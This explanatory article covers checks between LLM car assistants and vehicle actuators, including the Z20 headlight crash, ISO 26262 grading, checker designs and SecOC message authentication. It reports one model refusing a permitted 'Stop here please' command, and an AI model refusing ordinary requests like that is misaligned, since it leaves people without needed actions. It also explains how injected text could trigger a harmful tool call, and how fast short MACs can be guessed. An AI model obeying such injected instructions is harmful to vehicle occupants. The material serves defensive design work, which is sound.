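# Authenticating and rate-limiting actuator commands that come from language models

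## How a language model's request becomes an actuator command

Many new cars have a voice assistant that runs on a large language model and can operate parts of the car as well as answer questions. When a driver asks for more heat, the model's output leads other software to send an actuator command, which is a message that makes part of the vehicle act, such as a lamp, lock, brake or steering motor. Cars have carried such messages on internal networks for decades, but commands that originate from a trained model, rather than from rules an engineer wrote, are newer. The model can misread a request, and an outsider can deliberately mislead it, so engineers place checks between the assistant and the actuators. They authenticate messages, restrict which ones the assistant may send and how often, and compare each command with what the car is doing at the time.

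In February 2026, a voice command turned off the headlights of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, while it was on a highway in China at night. According to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), the owner reported that a request to turn off the reading light also switched off the headlights, that attempts to turn them back on failed, and that the car then hit a guardrail. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the driver asked the voice assistant to turn the headlights back on and it replied that the operation could not be completed. In dashcam footage of the crash, the occupants seem to be talking normally just afterwards, according to Ismail (2026) in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*.

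Lynk & Co confirmed the incident within about a day. Mu Jun, an executive at the company, apologised on Weibo on 26 February and announced an over-the-air update to the voice control software. Since that update, drivers of a moving Z20 can turn off the headlights only by hand (Gasgoo, *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*, 2026).

Most accounts say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger. An opinion article, CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn't Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots*, blames the lack of a headlight stalk, but owners of the brand told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on. It is also unclear what kind of software misread the request. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle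 Engineering Association, told Global Times that the cause was a voice-recognition and logic-control issue in the cockpit system. That description would fit a large language model or an older command parser equally well, so the case is good evidence about how an assistant's command reaches a lamp but weaker evidence about language models in particular.

Owners of other cars soon ran their own tests, and Internet Info Agency (2026) compared the results on 27 February. Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 switched off their headlights while driving when someone said "turn off all lights", although Zeekr's customer support said that voice control does this only in Park. Tesla's cars prompted the driver to park first, Xiaomi's required Park, and XPeng's allowed the function only through a shortcut the owner had set up. Ismail, citing the news site CnEVPost, reported that cars in these tests mostly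 blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague one about all the lights.

Regulators have since proposed a stricter rule than Lynk & Co's. On 20 October 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft revision of GB 4785, the mandatory national standard on exterior lamps, which Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) covers in English. The draft would forbid switching exterior lamps off by voice. A car that lets people switch them on by voice would have to show them where the manual switch is. 快科技's *工信部公开征求意见* (2026) explains that the second requirement is meant to prevent a voice failure from leaving the driver with no way to control the lights, a situation close to the one the Z20's driver described. 王 (2026), in *车灯“炫技”，要有边界了*, cautions that the ban covers a defined list of lamps and not every light inside and outside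 the car. The ministry is taking comments until 19 December, and 央广网's *智驾“小蓝灯”谁能装？* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the planned start date. A separate draft would require physical controls for lighting, wipers and several other functions, and Roepel (2026), in *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars*, expects it to apply from 1 July 2027.

### From speech to the lamp

In older cars, the headlight switch closed a circuit. In many current cars, as Gasgoo explains, a few central computers called domain controllers operate the lights, windows and air conditioning in software, so any input connected to those computers could in principle operate any of these devices. The reading-light request illustrates the steps between the input and the device. Cars differ in how they divide these steps among computers, and the details below describe a typical arrangement, not the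 Z20's.

Speech recognition first turns the sound from the microphones into text, either in the car or in a data centre. An error here, such as losing the word "reading", carries through every later step. The text may also leave the car. According to *Voice Commands*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, the company processes transcriptions in the cloud, deletes them promptly and does not collect the audio.

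The language model then receives the transcription along with other text, usually including the maker's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can request, with a name and a set of permitted arguments. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the function and fills in the arguments. For the reading light, the call might name a function "set_lamp" with the arguments "reading" and "off". A call with "all" in place of "reading" would be just as well formed. The tool call has no effect on the car until another program acts on it.

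Before a request becomes an actuator command, the system can decide how to handle it. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this decision as a separate problem in *From Intent to Action*. They describe each case as x = (c, s, v, T), where c is the transcribed command, s is information about the speaker, v is the state of the vehicle and T is the set of available tools. The model must choose one of seven outcomes: execute the command, refuse it, ask for clarification, require confirmation, leave the action to the driver, start an emergency response, or make no tool call because no suitable tool exists. In their reference answers, the model executes a driver's request for 72 degrees while parked, requires confirmation when a passenger asks a parked car to unlock all its doors, and leaves the action to the driver when the driver asks to turn off lane assist at highway speed.

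Afroze and colleagues tested three commercial models, GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models. Each chose to execute the request in two or three of the 161 scenarios that called for a different response. That is under 2%, but the scenarios included an accurate transcription and correct information about the speaker, neither of which is guaranteed in a real car. The researchers conclude that a separate layer has to verify tool permissions and vehicle state before any function runs.

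A program on the connected platform, the computer that runs infotainment, apps, outside connections and usually the assistant, receives the tool call. The program translates the call into the signals that the rest of the vehicle uses, and one vague argument can become many commands for lamps inside and outside the car. The owners' tests are consistent with this. If a car blocks "turn off the headlights" but carries out "turn off all lights", the car probably checks the wording or the recognised intent before the translation, not the resulting command to the headlamps. A check on that final command would work however the request was phrased.

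A gateway usually sits between the connected platform and the networks that control driving and lighting, and it passes or blocks messages between them. A simple gateway decides by message type and source network, so if the maker has opened a route for headlight commands from the platform, it forwards mistaken commands as well as intended ones. The degree of separation depends on the design. The Z20 uses a centralised electronic architecture, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on 1 March that it initially did not adequately isolate permissions for safety-critical functions.

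Beyond the gateway, the message travels on a bus, a line shared by many units. The most common kind is the Controller Area Network, or CAN, which Bosch introduced in the 1980s. A classic CAN message, or frame, holds an identifier of 11 or 29 bits, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. Every unit receives every frame and uses the identifiers to pick out the ones it needs. The identifier indicates the message's content and priority, but no field in the frame proves who sent it. Some truck protocols include the sender's address in the identifier, but any other unit on the bus can write the same address. The checksum detects damage from electrical noise, but a forger can compute a correct one for any message.

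The command ends at an electronic control unit (ECU), one of dozens of small computers in a car that each run one or more vehicle functions. The ECU for the exterior lamps reads a few bits from the frame and cuts the current to the headlights. It receives neither the driver's words nor the tool call, so it cannot detect that the driver meant the reading light. The maker could, however, supply it with other information, such as the car's speed or whether it is dark.

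A message authentication code (MAC) provides the authentication that CAN lacks. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short value from the key and the message and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the values differ. An intruder on the bus who doesn't have the key can produce a valid value only by guessing. The intruder could still record a genuine message and resend it, so the computation also includes a freshness value, a counter or time value that lets the receiver detect the repeat. The industry standard for this scheme is called SecOC. A matching MAC shows that a holder of the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show why the message was sent, so if the connected platform holds the key and the model on it misunderstands the driver, the mistaken command will still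 have a valid MAC.

The same limit applies when someone causes the error on purpose. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow instructions its user did not give. It works because a model receives its maker's instructions, its user's request and any outside material as one stream of input, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. An assistant that reads out messages or searches the web takes in text written by strangers, some of which may be phrased as a command. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on deployed assistants. No one has reported an attack on the Z20, but an injected instruction to turn off all lights could produce the same tool call as the misread request did, and every unit after the model would receive identical input.

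### What assistants in production cars can operate

The harm a bad tool call can do depends on which functions the manufacturer has connected. On 30 April 2026, Google began replacing Google Assistant with its Gemini model in cars that have Google software built in (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*). GM (2026) said about 4 million of its vehicles in the United States were eligible, going back to model year 2022. The language model is therefore reaching cars that people already own, whose networks GM designed some years earlier.

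Google advertises that people can control the climate and seating in these cars by describing what they want in natural language. PPC Land's *Gemini is replacing Google Assistant in cars* gives an example in which someone says "It's foggy and freezing in here" and Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the defroster, though the speaker named neither function. Because requests can be this loose, nobody can list in advance all the sentences that will lead to a given command.

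Grok, the language model in Tesla's cars, could not operate any vehicle function when it arrived in July 2025. Electrek reported, citing Tesla's release notes, that by the 2026 Summer Update Grok could make calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. The voice commands listed in the owner's manual cover more functions, including the wipers and their speed, the charge port, starting and stopping charging, and Sentry Mode, the car's alarm and camera system.

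Waymo, the robotaxi company, separates cabin control from driving more strictly. Riders in its Ojai vehicles can use Gemini to control the cabin, such as by setting the air conditioning to 65 degrees. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car. The announcement does not explain how the two are technically separated.

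Most of these functions are for comfort, and a mistake with the glovebox is a nuisance. Wipers and defrosters also affect safety, because a driver who loses them in heavy rain or on a freezing morning can't see the road. Exterior lamps affect safety too, and the February 2026 tests found that voice commands could operate them in several brands. A function that sounds harmless can be dangerous when it fails, which is one reason the industry grades functions by the consequences of failure, on a scale called ASIL.

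### Four questions about one command

Protections for actuator commands serve different purposes, which public discussion of the Z20 tended to confuse. A message authentication code (MAC) can identify who sent a command, at least down to the unit or program that holds the key. The Z20 command would have passed this check, so a MAC would not have stopped it. Nothing suggests that the command came from anywhere but the car's own voice system.

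Permissions determine whether that sender may send such a command at all. A maker can keep an allow list of the only messages a given sender may transmit, and leave headlight commands off it. The CleanTechnica article argues for this approach as an application of least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. China's draft lighting rule would have much the same effect, because it bars the voice function from switching off the listed lamps, whether the car is moving or parked.

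Bounds on the value matter little for a lamp that is either on or off, but they matter more for a command that carries a number. A receiver can accept a cabin temperature of 65 degrees Fahrenheit and reject one of 165 without knowing who asked or why. It can also limit how fast a value changes and how many commands it accepts in a given time without knowing either. Even a lamp can need a limit on the number of commands, because headlights that switch on and off many times a minute would be dangerous even if each command is valid.

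Lynk & Co's update addressed the remaining question of whether a command is appropriate in the current situation. Turning off the headlights is fine in a garage but dangerous on a dark highway. Gasgoo describes a "safety gate" in cars that refused the command. Before acting, the software checks the car's speed and whether it is night, then rejects the request or asks for confirmation. This preserves more convenience than a flat ban, but it requires trustworthy readings of speed and light. It also protects only against commands that pass through the gate. Mu Jun described a change to the voice control system, and if the new check exists only there, a headlight command that reached the lamp's ECU by another route would bypass it.

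None of these checks can determine what the driver meant. If the Z20 had been stationary in a lit car park, the same misreading could have passed all four checks and left the driver with the headlights off.

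## Deciding which vehicle functions the model may reach

A car maker's engineers settle much of this problem years before anyone speaks to the assistant, when they decide which functions the connected platform can command. They usually base the decision on ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard was not written with language models in mind, but its method still applies because it starts from the harm a wrong command could do, which is the same whether the command came from a switch or a model.

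### Grading a hazard

The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, such as the headlights going out. Because headlights that go out at noon harm nobody, engineers always pair a hazard with a situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard calls this pair a hazardous event.

Engineers then rate each hazardous event on three scales, described in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure is how often a car is in the situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability is how well an average driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

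The sum of the three numbers determines the grade. A sum of 10, the highest possible, gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary engineering practice is enough.

Headlight failure on an unlit road is a good worked example because two published analyses cover it. Dantas and Nigam (2022), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, rate headlamps that turn off unintentionally during night driving at S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The table lists this rating with another of theirs and three illustrative ones.

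| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Sum | Grade | Origin of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamps turn off during night driving | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C | Dantas and Nigam |
| The same, if most drivers could cope | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B | Illustrative |
| High beam drops to low beam with no oncoming car | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A | Dantas and Nigam |
| Steering turns by itself at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D | Illustrative |
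| Reading lamp turns off at night | 0 | 4 | 1 | – | QM | Illustrative |

The other analysis is the *Safety Use Case Example* (2025) from AUTOSAR, the industry partnership that standardises much of the software in ECUs. It grades total loss of the low beam as ASIL B and names a curvy, unlit rural road as the most critical situation. It doesn't publish the three ratings behind the grade, so readers can't tell which of them differ from Dantas and Nigam's. The difference may be small, because moving any one rating by one class moves the grade by one level. Dantas and Nigam's own example is inconsistent by that much, since its machine-readable version has E4 where the text has E3, which would make the same event ASIL D.

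The addition is exact, but the ratings being added are judgements. The Z20 driver's report that the lights would not come back on supports a controllability rating of C3. Schildbach also expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 for most hazards in highly automated cars, where there may be nobody able to take over. A function rated ASIL B with an attentive driver can then be rated ASIL C.

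ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a language model can misread a vague request without any broken part or programming bug. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of failure. The people in the car cannot tell which kind has occurred, so the ISO 26262 grade is still a fair measure of how much a maker should let depend on the model.

### What a grade demands of the software

For each hazardous event rated above QM, engineers write a safety goal. AUTOSAR's goal for the example is to prevent total loss of the low beam. The safe state is "low beam activated", and the car has 500 milliseconds to reach it after a fault. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its ASIL, and so does every component that implements one. If an assistant could turn off the low beam on its own authority, the model would be one of those components, and the maker would have to develop it to ASIL B.

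It is hard to see how a maker could do that with a general-purpose model. Nobody can test software exhaustively, as Schildbach notes, so the standard relies mainly on a controlled development process that runs from written requirements to finished code. A car maker that buys a model from an AI company did not run that process. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that such a maker has no control over the training data or training decisions and sees little of the model's internals.

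The standard offers a way around the process for components shown to have a good enough record in use. For ASIL B, Schildbach gives the limit as 100 incidents per billion hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each driver makes one request an hour and the model gets one request in a million dangerously wrong. There would then be 1,000 incidents per billion hours, ten times the limit.

For a function that has an ASIL, a maker can realistically either keep it out of the model's reach or put a component with the required ASIL between the model and the actuator. Both options depend on keeping the assistant's software from interfering with the rest of the vehicle's systems.

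### Separating the assistant from graded software

By default, ISO 26262 requires the maker to develop all programs that share an ECU to the highest ASIL among them. An unrated assistant on the same computer as an ASIL B lamp controller would therefore have to meet ASIL B too. The exception is freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one element cannot cause a more critical element to violate a safety requirement. Designers now face this rule often because makers are moving functions onto fewer, larger computers. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) describes how integrity levels restrict which functions can be placed together, how engineers allocate tasks and how they isolate memory.

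Interference can happen in memory, in timing or in the exchange of information. A bug might make the assistant write to the memory address where the lamp controller stores the state of the light switch. A memory protection unit, hardware that confines each program to its own region of memory, blocks the write. The assistant might also occupy the processor for so long that the lamp controller runs late. Engineers guard against this delay with a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer or triggers another reaction if critical software fails to signal it on schedule.

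Messages between programs can go wrong in more ways. AUTOSAR's list includes corruption, delay, loss, repetition, insertion and masquerade, in which a message appears to come from a different sender. With end-to-end protection, the sending program adds a checksum and a counter, and the receiving program verifies both to detect errors introduced by any software in between. In the headlamp example, if the message with the ignition state is faulty for 200 milliseconds, the ECU turns the low beam on. AUTOSAR allows another 200 milliseconds for a halogen bulb to reach full brightness and keeps 100 in reserve, which accounts for all 500 milliseconds. Like CAN's own checksum, end-to-end protection guards against faults but doesn't protect against forged messages.

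Conventional ECUs have weak points even without a language model, and AUTOSAR acknowledges them. Its specifications don't divide up the basic software, the layer that holds the operating system and the drivers, because much of that layer needs full access to memory. Any code in the layer can accidentally reset the watchdog, and trusted code can accidentally disable the timing protection.

A large central computer usually separates the assistant from the vehicle functions with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems that divides one machine into several virtual ones. Each virtual machine gets its own memory and share of processor time. The assistant can run under Linux in one while the vehicle functions run under AUTOSAR in another. If the hypervisor gives only the AUTOSAR machine access to the CAN hardware, the assistant cannot put a frame on the bus and can only pass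 a request over a channel that the maker has defined.

These protections depend on a trustworthy hypervisor. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), running Linux and AUTOSAR on one chip requires certified separation by the hypervisor, predictable interrupt handling, and hardware memory protection. The paper treats this as a system-wide problem that a better processor core would not solve. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) also finds significant challenges in memory, timing and execution on AUTOSAR's newer platform for powerful computers.

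Even a perfect partition doesn't solve the Z20 problem. If a request to turn off the headlights arrives on time, uncorrupted and through the proper channel, it isn't interference as the standard defines it, and the partition delivers it. Separation protects the lamp software from an assistant that crashes, but a different safeguard is needed against one that works normally and is wrong.

### Splitting a requirement between a model and a checker

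That remedy rests on a rule called ASIL decomposition. Engineers may replace one safety requirement with two, usually at lower grades, if each of two elements could satisfy the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, and an ASIL B requirement can become two at ASIL A, each written A(B) to show the original grade in brackets. AUTOSAR does this with the headlights, giving the left and right lamps separate circuits, each at A(B), so that no single fault can put out both.

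The rule also allows any grade to be split into the same grade plus QM, so that one element carries the whole safety requirement and the other carries none. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists this split among its combinations, and AUTOSAR uses it without a learned component. The software that routes the ignition message through the ECU is QM(B), and the software that detects faults in the message is B(B). The command that powers the lamps also travels along a QM path, because separate circuits measure the current each lamp draws. If the current doesn't match the request, the ECU turns on the daytime running lights instead.

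Splitting a safety requirement this way suits language models. Suppose, for example, that headlights must stay on while a car is moving in the dark. The model and the connected platform would be rated QM(B) and could propose any command. A small checker in front of the lamp, working like the safety gate described earlier, would be rated B(B). To meet this requirement, the maker needs evidence about the checker rather than about the model's accuracy. The checker might be a few lines of conventional code, and it can also enforce numeric limits.

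The design then depends on the checker being independent of the connected platform, and that independence is easy to lose. If the checker gets the car's speed from the platform, a fault there can produce both a bad command and the false reading that lets it through. If the two share unprotected memory, a fault in one can corrupt the other, so decomposition requires the separation described above. Some designs run supervision on a safety island, a set of dedicated processor cores that monitor the main computer from outside. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which software verifies the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while the car is running.

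A second language model would make a poor checker. Schildbach cites studies in which separate teams wrote the same program and their versions were likely to contain the same errors. Two models trained on similar text and given the same faulty transcript probably have more in common than those programs did.

Dantas and Nigam, drawing on earlier safety literature, estimate that plausibility checks catch about 95% of failures, so they do not assume that such monitors will always reach a safe state. The figure describes faults in conventional systems and shouldn't be used as a detection rate for a model's mistakes. A simple rule such as "no headlights off while moving" could do much better on the one hazard it addresses, while a checker that must judge whether a lane change is sensible could do much worse.

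A checker of this design also cannot supply a missing command, only block a bad one. This hardly matters for headlights, which stay on when the checker rejects a request to turn them off, but it is dangerous when the model fails to send a needed command to stop the car. Schildbach makes a related criticism of the standard, which tacitly assumes that a car is safe once a faulty function switches off, even though an automated car in traffic has to keep driving.

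### Two ways to connect a model to a self-driving car

Unlike the production assistants described earlier, some research systems connect language models to driving itself. Two of these systems use Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving cars, but they set different limits on which functions the model can reach.

*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Talk2Drive, a Purdue University system installed in a 2019 Lexus RX450h whose steering, throttle, brakes and gears accept electronic commands. The system combines a transcript of the passenger's request with sentences describing the weather, the speed limit and the positions of nearby traffic, and sends this text to GPT-4 in the cloud. GPT-4 returns a short program, which the car runs. The published example program engages the vehicle, sets a target speed of 40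 and adjusts how far ahead on its path the steering controller aims. Autoware follows the new settings, and the commands reach the actuators over the CAN bus.

Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* stresses that the language model did not drive the car and only assisted its existing features. That is partly right, since Autoware still followed the path, but an error in target speed or aiming distance still affects the throttle or the steering.

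A program must pass two checks before it reaches the car. The first discards any program with an invalid format, and the second blocks settings that are unsafe for the situation, such as a target speed above the limit. A person also sat in the driver's seat throughout, ready to take over. On the highway, drivers who gave direct commands took over in 7% of trials, compared with 33% with a system that reacted to keywords. When they only hinted at what they wanted, the rates were 31% and 77%. The takeover rate reflects dissatisfaction more than danger. The safety results are less clear than the paper's summary of them. In trials where the car did not yield at an intersection, the average time to collision was 0.94 seconds. The paper describes this as above the researchers' 1.5-second threshold, but it is below it. Human drivers were also below the threshold, averaging 1.14 seconds.

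*Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) describes the other system, from the Technical University of Munich. The model fills in a short form with a category, an action and any parameters, such as a maximum speed of 90 km/h. The computer never executes the model's output directly. A separate program looks up the action in a list that the researchers wrote by hand, checks the parameters against fixed bounds and only then calls Autoware. The five categories are information, mission control (such as setting a destination), configuration (such as keeping more distance), cooperation (such as overtaking) and intervention, which corrects the car's own perception or planning.

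A list of allowed actions is a better boundary than a check on free-form programs, because the checker would have to recognise every way a program could be harmful. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, translated 97.0% of 200 test instructions correctly. Five of its six errors were in the category or the action and one was in a parameter, so most of its errors produced a different request from the one the passenger made. The list can't catch those errors if the wrong action is also on it. Without the handful of worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to 73.0%.

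However, high-level commands can still be dangerous, and a single dangerous entry limits how safe the list can be. In the simulated test drive, the phrase "The traffic light is green, you can go" made the car override a red light. The researchers included this command so that a passenger could correct a car that had misread a signal. Under ISO 26262, though, an automated car entering a junction against a red light might be rated S3, E4 and C3 (again, an illustrative rating), which is ASIL D. According to the paper, Autoware applies its own safety checks to cooperation requests such as overtaking. An intervention is meant to overrule Autoware, so the same checks can't simply be applied to it.

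### Thirty spoken commands and four models

Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive's public code with later models. In the version they ran, the model picks a ready-made script, such as one that changes lane or stops, and the script actuates the vehicle. For each of four models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They compared each model's choices with those of Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules. The distances below are those a car travels at 100 km/h during the longest delay.

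| Model | Mean delay, speech to script | Longest delay | Distance at 100 km/h | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 128 m | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 126 m | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 145 m | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model alone) | 105.07 s | 2.9 km | 63.3% |

The last column measures agreement with the keyword-rule baseline, which the researchers use only to compare the models' consistency, not their correctness. When the speaker said "Please speed up", the keyword rules and all four models chose a lane change to the left, though simply speeding up might have been better. A model can therefore match the baseline by repeating its mistake, or differ from it by choosing a better action.

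When told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist, while the other three models chose to stop. No checker can supply a command that the model fails to issue, and this one was missing because of safety training, which teaches models to decline requests that look risky. When speech recognition returned an empty string for "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a script, a lane change to the left. Speech recognition also transcribed one English sentence into Welsh, but GPT-5.2 still picked the expected script.

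Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures happen but, as the researchers say, far too few to show how often. They are less careful when they conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion rests on two preview models, and they abandoned the test of one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was so slow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the table can't be used to judge how fast or accurate those are.

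Still, a faster model would not be enough for functions with tight deadlines. AUTOSAR's headlamp example allows 500 milliseconds from fault to safe state. In the York tests, speech recognition alone took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so even a model that answered instantly would have missed that deadline. For such functions the longest delay matters more than the mean, and that delay depends partly on a mobile network the car maker doesn't control when the model runs in the cloud.

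A three-second delay is acceptable for setting a destination or warming the cabin, but it is a serious problem for "Emergency, stop now", which Seegert and colleagues list among their example interventions. Their system took 1.7 seconds on average to translate an instruction. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in that time, before the stop command reaches Autoware.

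## Authenticating messages on the vehicle bus

A maker can decide which functions the connected platform may command, but on an ordinary CAN bus any other unit can send the same commands. As an example of the danger, Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson (2019), in *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles*, cite the security researchers Miller and Valasek, who took control of a vehicle over the internet in 2015. SecOC, the AUTOSAR standard, addresses the problem by adding a message authentication code (MAC) to each protected message. Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Ethernet* that carmakers have used SecOC for over a decade in hundreds of millions of systems.

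AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) defines the message format and the checks, and AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) describes the software module that performs them in an ECU. Some details may have changed since, because AUTOSAR's *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) introduced a newer release. AUTOSAR's *Release Event R26-11* announced that another would be presented on 3 December 2026.

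### From a command to a protected frame

Suppose, for illustration, that a central computer sends the lamp ECU a four-byte headlight command and that its message counter stands at 300. The SecOC module in the sending computer joins three items end to end and computes the MAC from them with the secret key K:

MAC = CMAC(K, data identifier | payload | complete freshness value)

The payload is the command itself, so any change to it produces a different MAC. The data identifier is a 16-bit number that identifies the kind of message. It prevents an intruder from passing off a valid message as another kind that uses the same key. The freshness value in this example is the counter.

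CMAC is a standard algorithm built on the AES cipher. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a key, and CMAC chains these steps so that the result depends on every bit of the input. With an eight-byte counter, the input in this example is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes, which fits in one 16-byte block.

The MAC is 128 bits (16 bytes) long, twice what a classic CAN frame can carry, so in this example the sender keeps only the first 24 bits. It also sends only the last eight bits of the counter. Since 300 is 256 + 44, those bits hold the number 44. The finished frame contains four bytes of command, one byte of counter and three bytes of MAC. The sender then raises its counter to 301.

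If the sender can't compute a MAC, perhaps because its cryptographic hardware is busy, it retries up to a limit set by the maker. If every attempt fails, it normally discards the message, but the maker can configure it to send the message with a fixed pattern in place of the MAC. A receiver that checks MACs would almost certainly reject that message.

### Rebuilding the counter and checking the MAC

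The receiver needs all 64 bits of the counter to repeat the computation, but the message carries only the last eight. Separate software, the freshness manager, keeps track of the rest. If the last accepted message had the counter value 299, whose final byte is 43, and a 44 arrives, the new value must be 300. If the last value was 510, whose final byte is 254, and a 1 arrives, the final byte must have rolled over, so the new value is 513.

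The receiver now computes its own MAC from the data identifier, the payload it received and the rebuilt counter. It truncates the result to 24 bits and compares it with the 24-bit MAC in the frame. If they match, the module passes the command to the lamp software.

An intruder who recorded this frame and sent it again would fail. The receiver has already accepted 300, so it takes the next value whose low byte is 44, which is 556. The MAC in the recorded frame covers 300, so it doesn't match the MAC the receiver computes using 556.

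A mismatch can also occur when a receiver has missed more than 256 messages, because it then rebuilds a counter value that is too low and rejects a genuine command. SecOC therefore lets the receiver try again with the next counter value that has the same final bits. The receiver drops the message if all its attempts fail.

Depending on the configuration, the module reports the failure to the application and the freshness manager. Since 2020 the standard has also defined security events that the module can pass to the car's intrusion detection software. The application determines what the ECU does without the command. Turning on the low beam, as in AUTOSAR's headlamp example, is safe whether the message was forged or faulty. A function without an obvious safe state needs more thought, because rejecting a suspicious command leaves the ECU without one.

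Makers can also override the verification result so that a message with a wrong MAC still goes through. This is useful during development but risky to leave in a finished car. AUTOSAR describes one of the override settings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, setting it to "true" lets failed messages through, but in the parameter table, setting it to "false" skips the verification. An engineer who relied on the wrong description could disable the protection by accident.

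### Three profiles in an eight-byte frame

AUTOSAR defines three preset sets of lengths, called profiles, all of which use CMAC with a 128-bit key. The first three rows below come from the standard, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC bits in the frame | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| Freshness bits in the frame | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Complete freshness value | Length left to the maker | None | 64 bits |
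| Space left in 8 bytes | 4 bytes | 5 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Chance that a random MAC matches | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 16.8 million | 1 in 268 million |
| Average time to a match at 100 random tries a second | 47 hours | 47 hours | 31 days |

Profiles 1 and 3 use four of the frame's eight bytes. A lamp command needs only a few bits, so it still fits, but a message that already fills all eight bytes has to be split in two, which adds traffic to a bus that Rosenstatter and colleagues describe as already highly utilised. CAN FD, a later version of the bus, carries up to 64 bytes per frame, so the same four bytes take up about 6% of a full-size frame.

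SecOC can also leave the original message unchanged and send the MAC and freshness bits in a second frame. The second frame may repeat part of the first so that the receiver can pair them. This doubles the number of frames but leaves room for a longer MAC. Rosenstatter and colleagues suggest 44 bits of MAC and 20 bits of counter. Truck makers may have to use this method, because the SAE J1939 standard fixes the contents of certain frames so that equipment from different suppliers can read them. A supplier's unit without the key can still read the original message, but it can't verify it.

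Profile 2 saves a byte by leaving out the freshness value. AUTOSAR restricts it to cases where the units have no synchronised freshness value. It is a poor choice for actuator commands because the same command always produces the same MAC, so an intruder who records one genuine "headlights off" message can resend it at any time until the maker changes the key.

### Guessing a short MAC

A 24-bit MAC has 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible values. An intruder without the key who guesses at random needs that many tries on average, which takes 46.6 hours at 100 tries a second. The chance of success passes one half after about 32 hours. The four extra bits in Profile 3 make guessing take 16 times longer.

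These times are optimistic for two reasons. First, a receiver that makes two further attempts with other counter values gives each forged frame three chances to match, which reduces Profile 3's 31 days to about ten. Second, a CAN bus can carry far more than 100 tries a second. At 500 kilobits a second, a common speed, it can carry roughly 4,000 full frames a second, which reduces the average time for a 24-bit MAC, with one attempt per frame, to about 70 minutes. Such a flood would disrupt other traffic and be easy to detect if some part of the car monitors for it.

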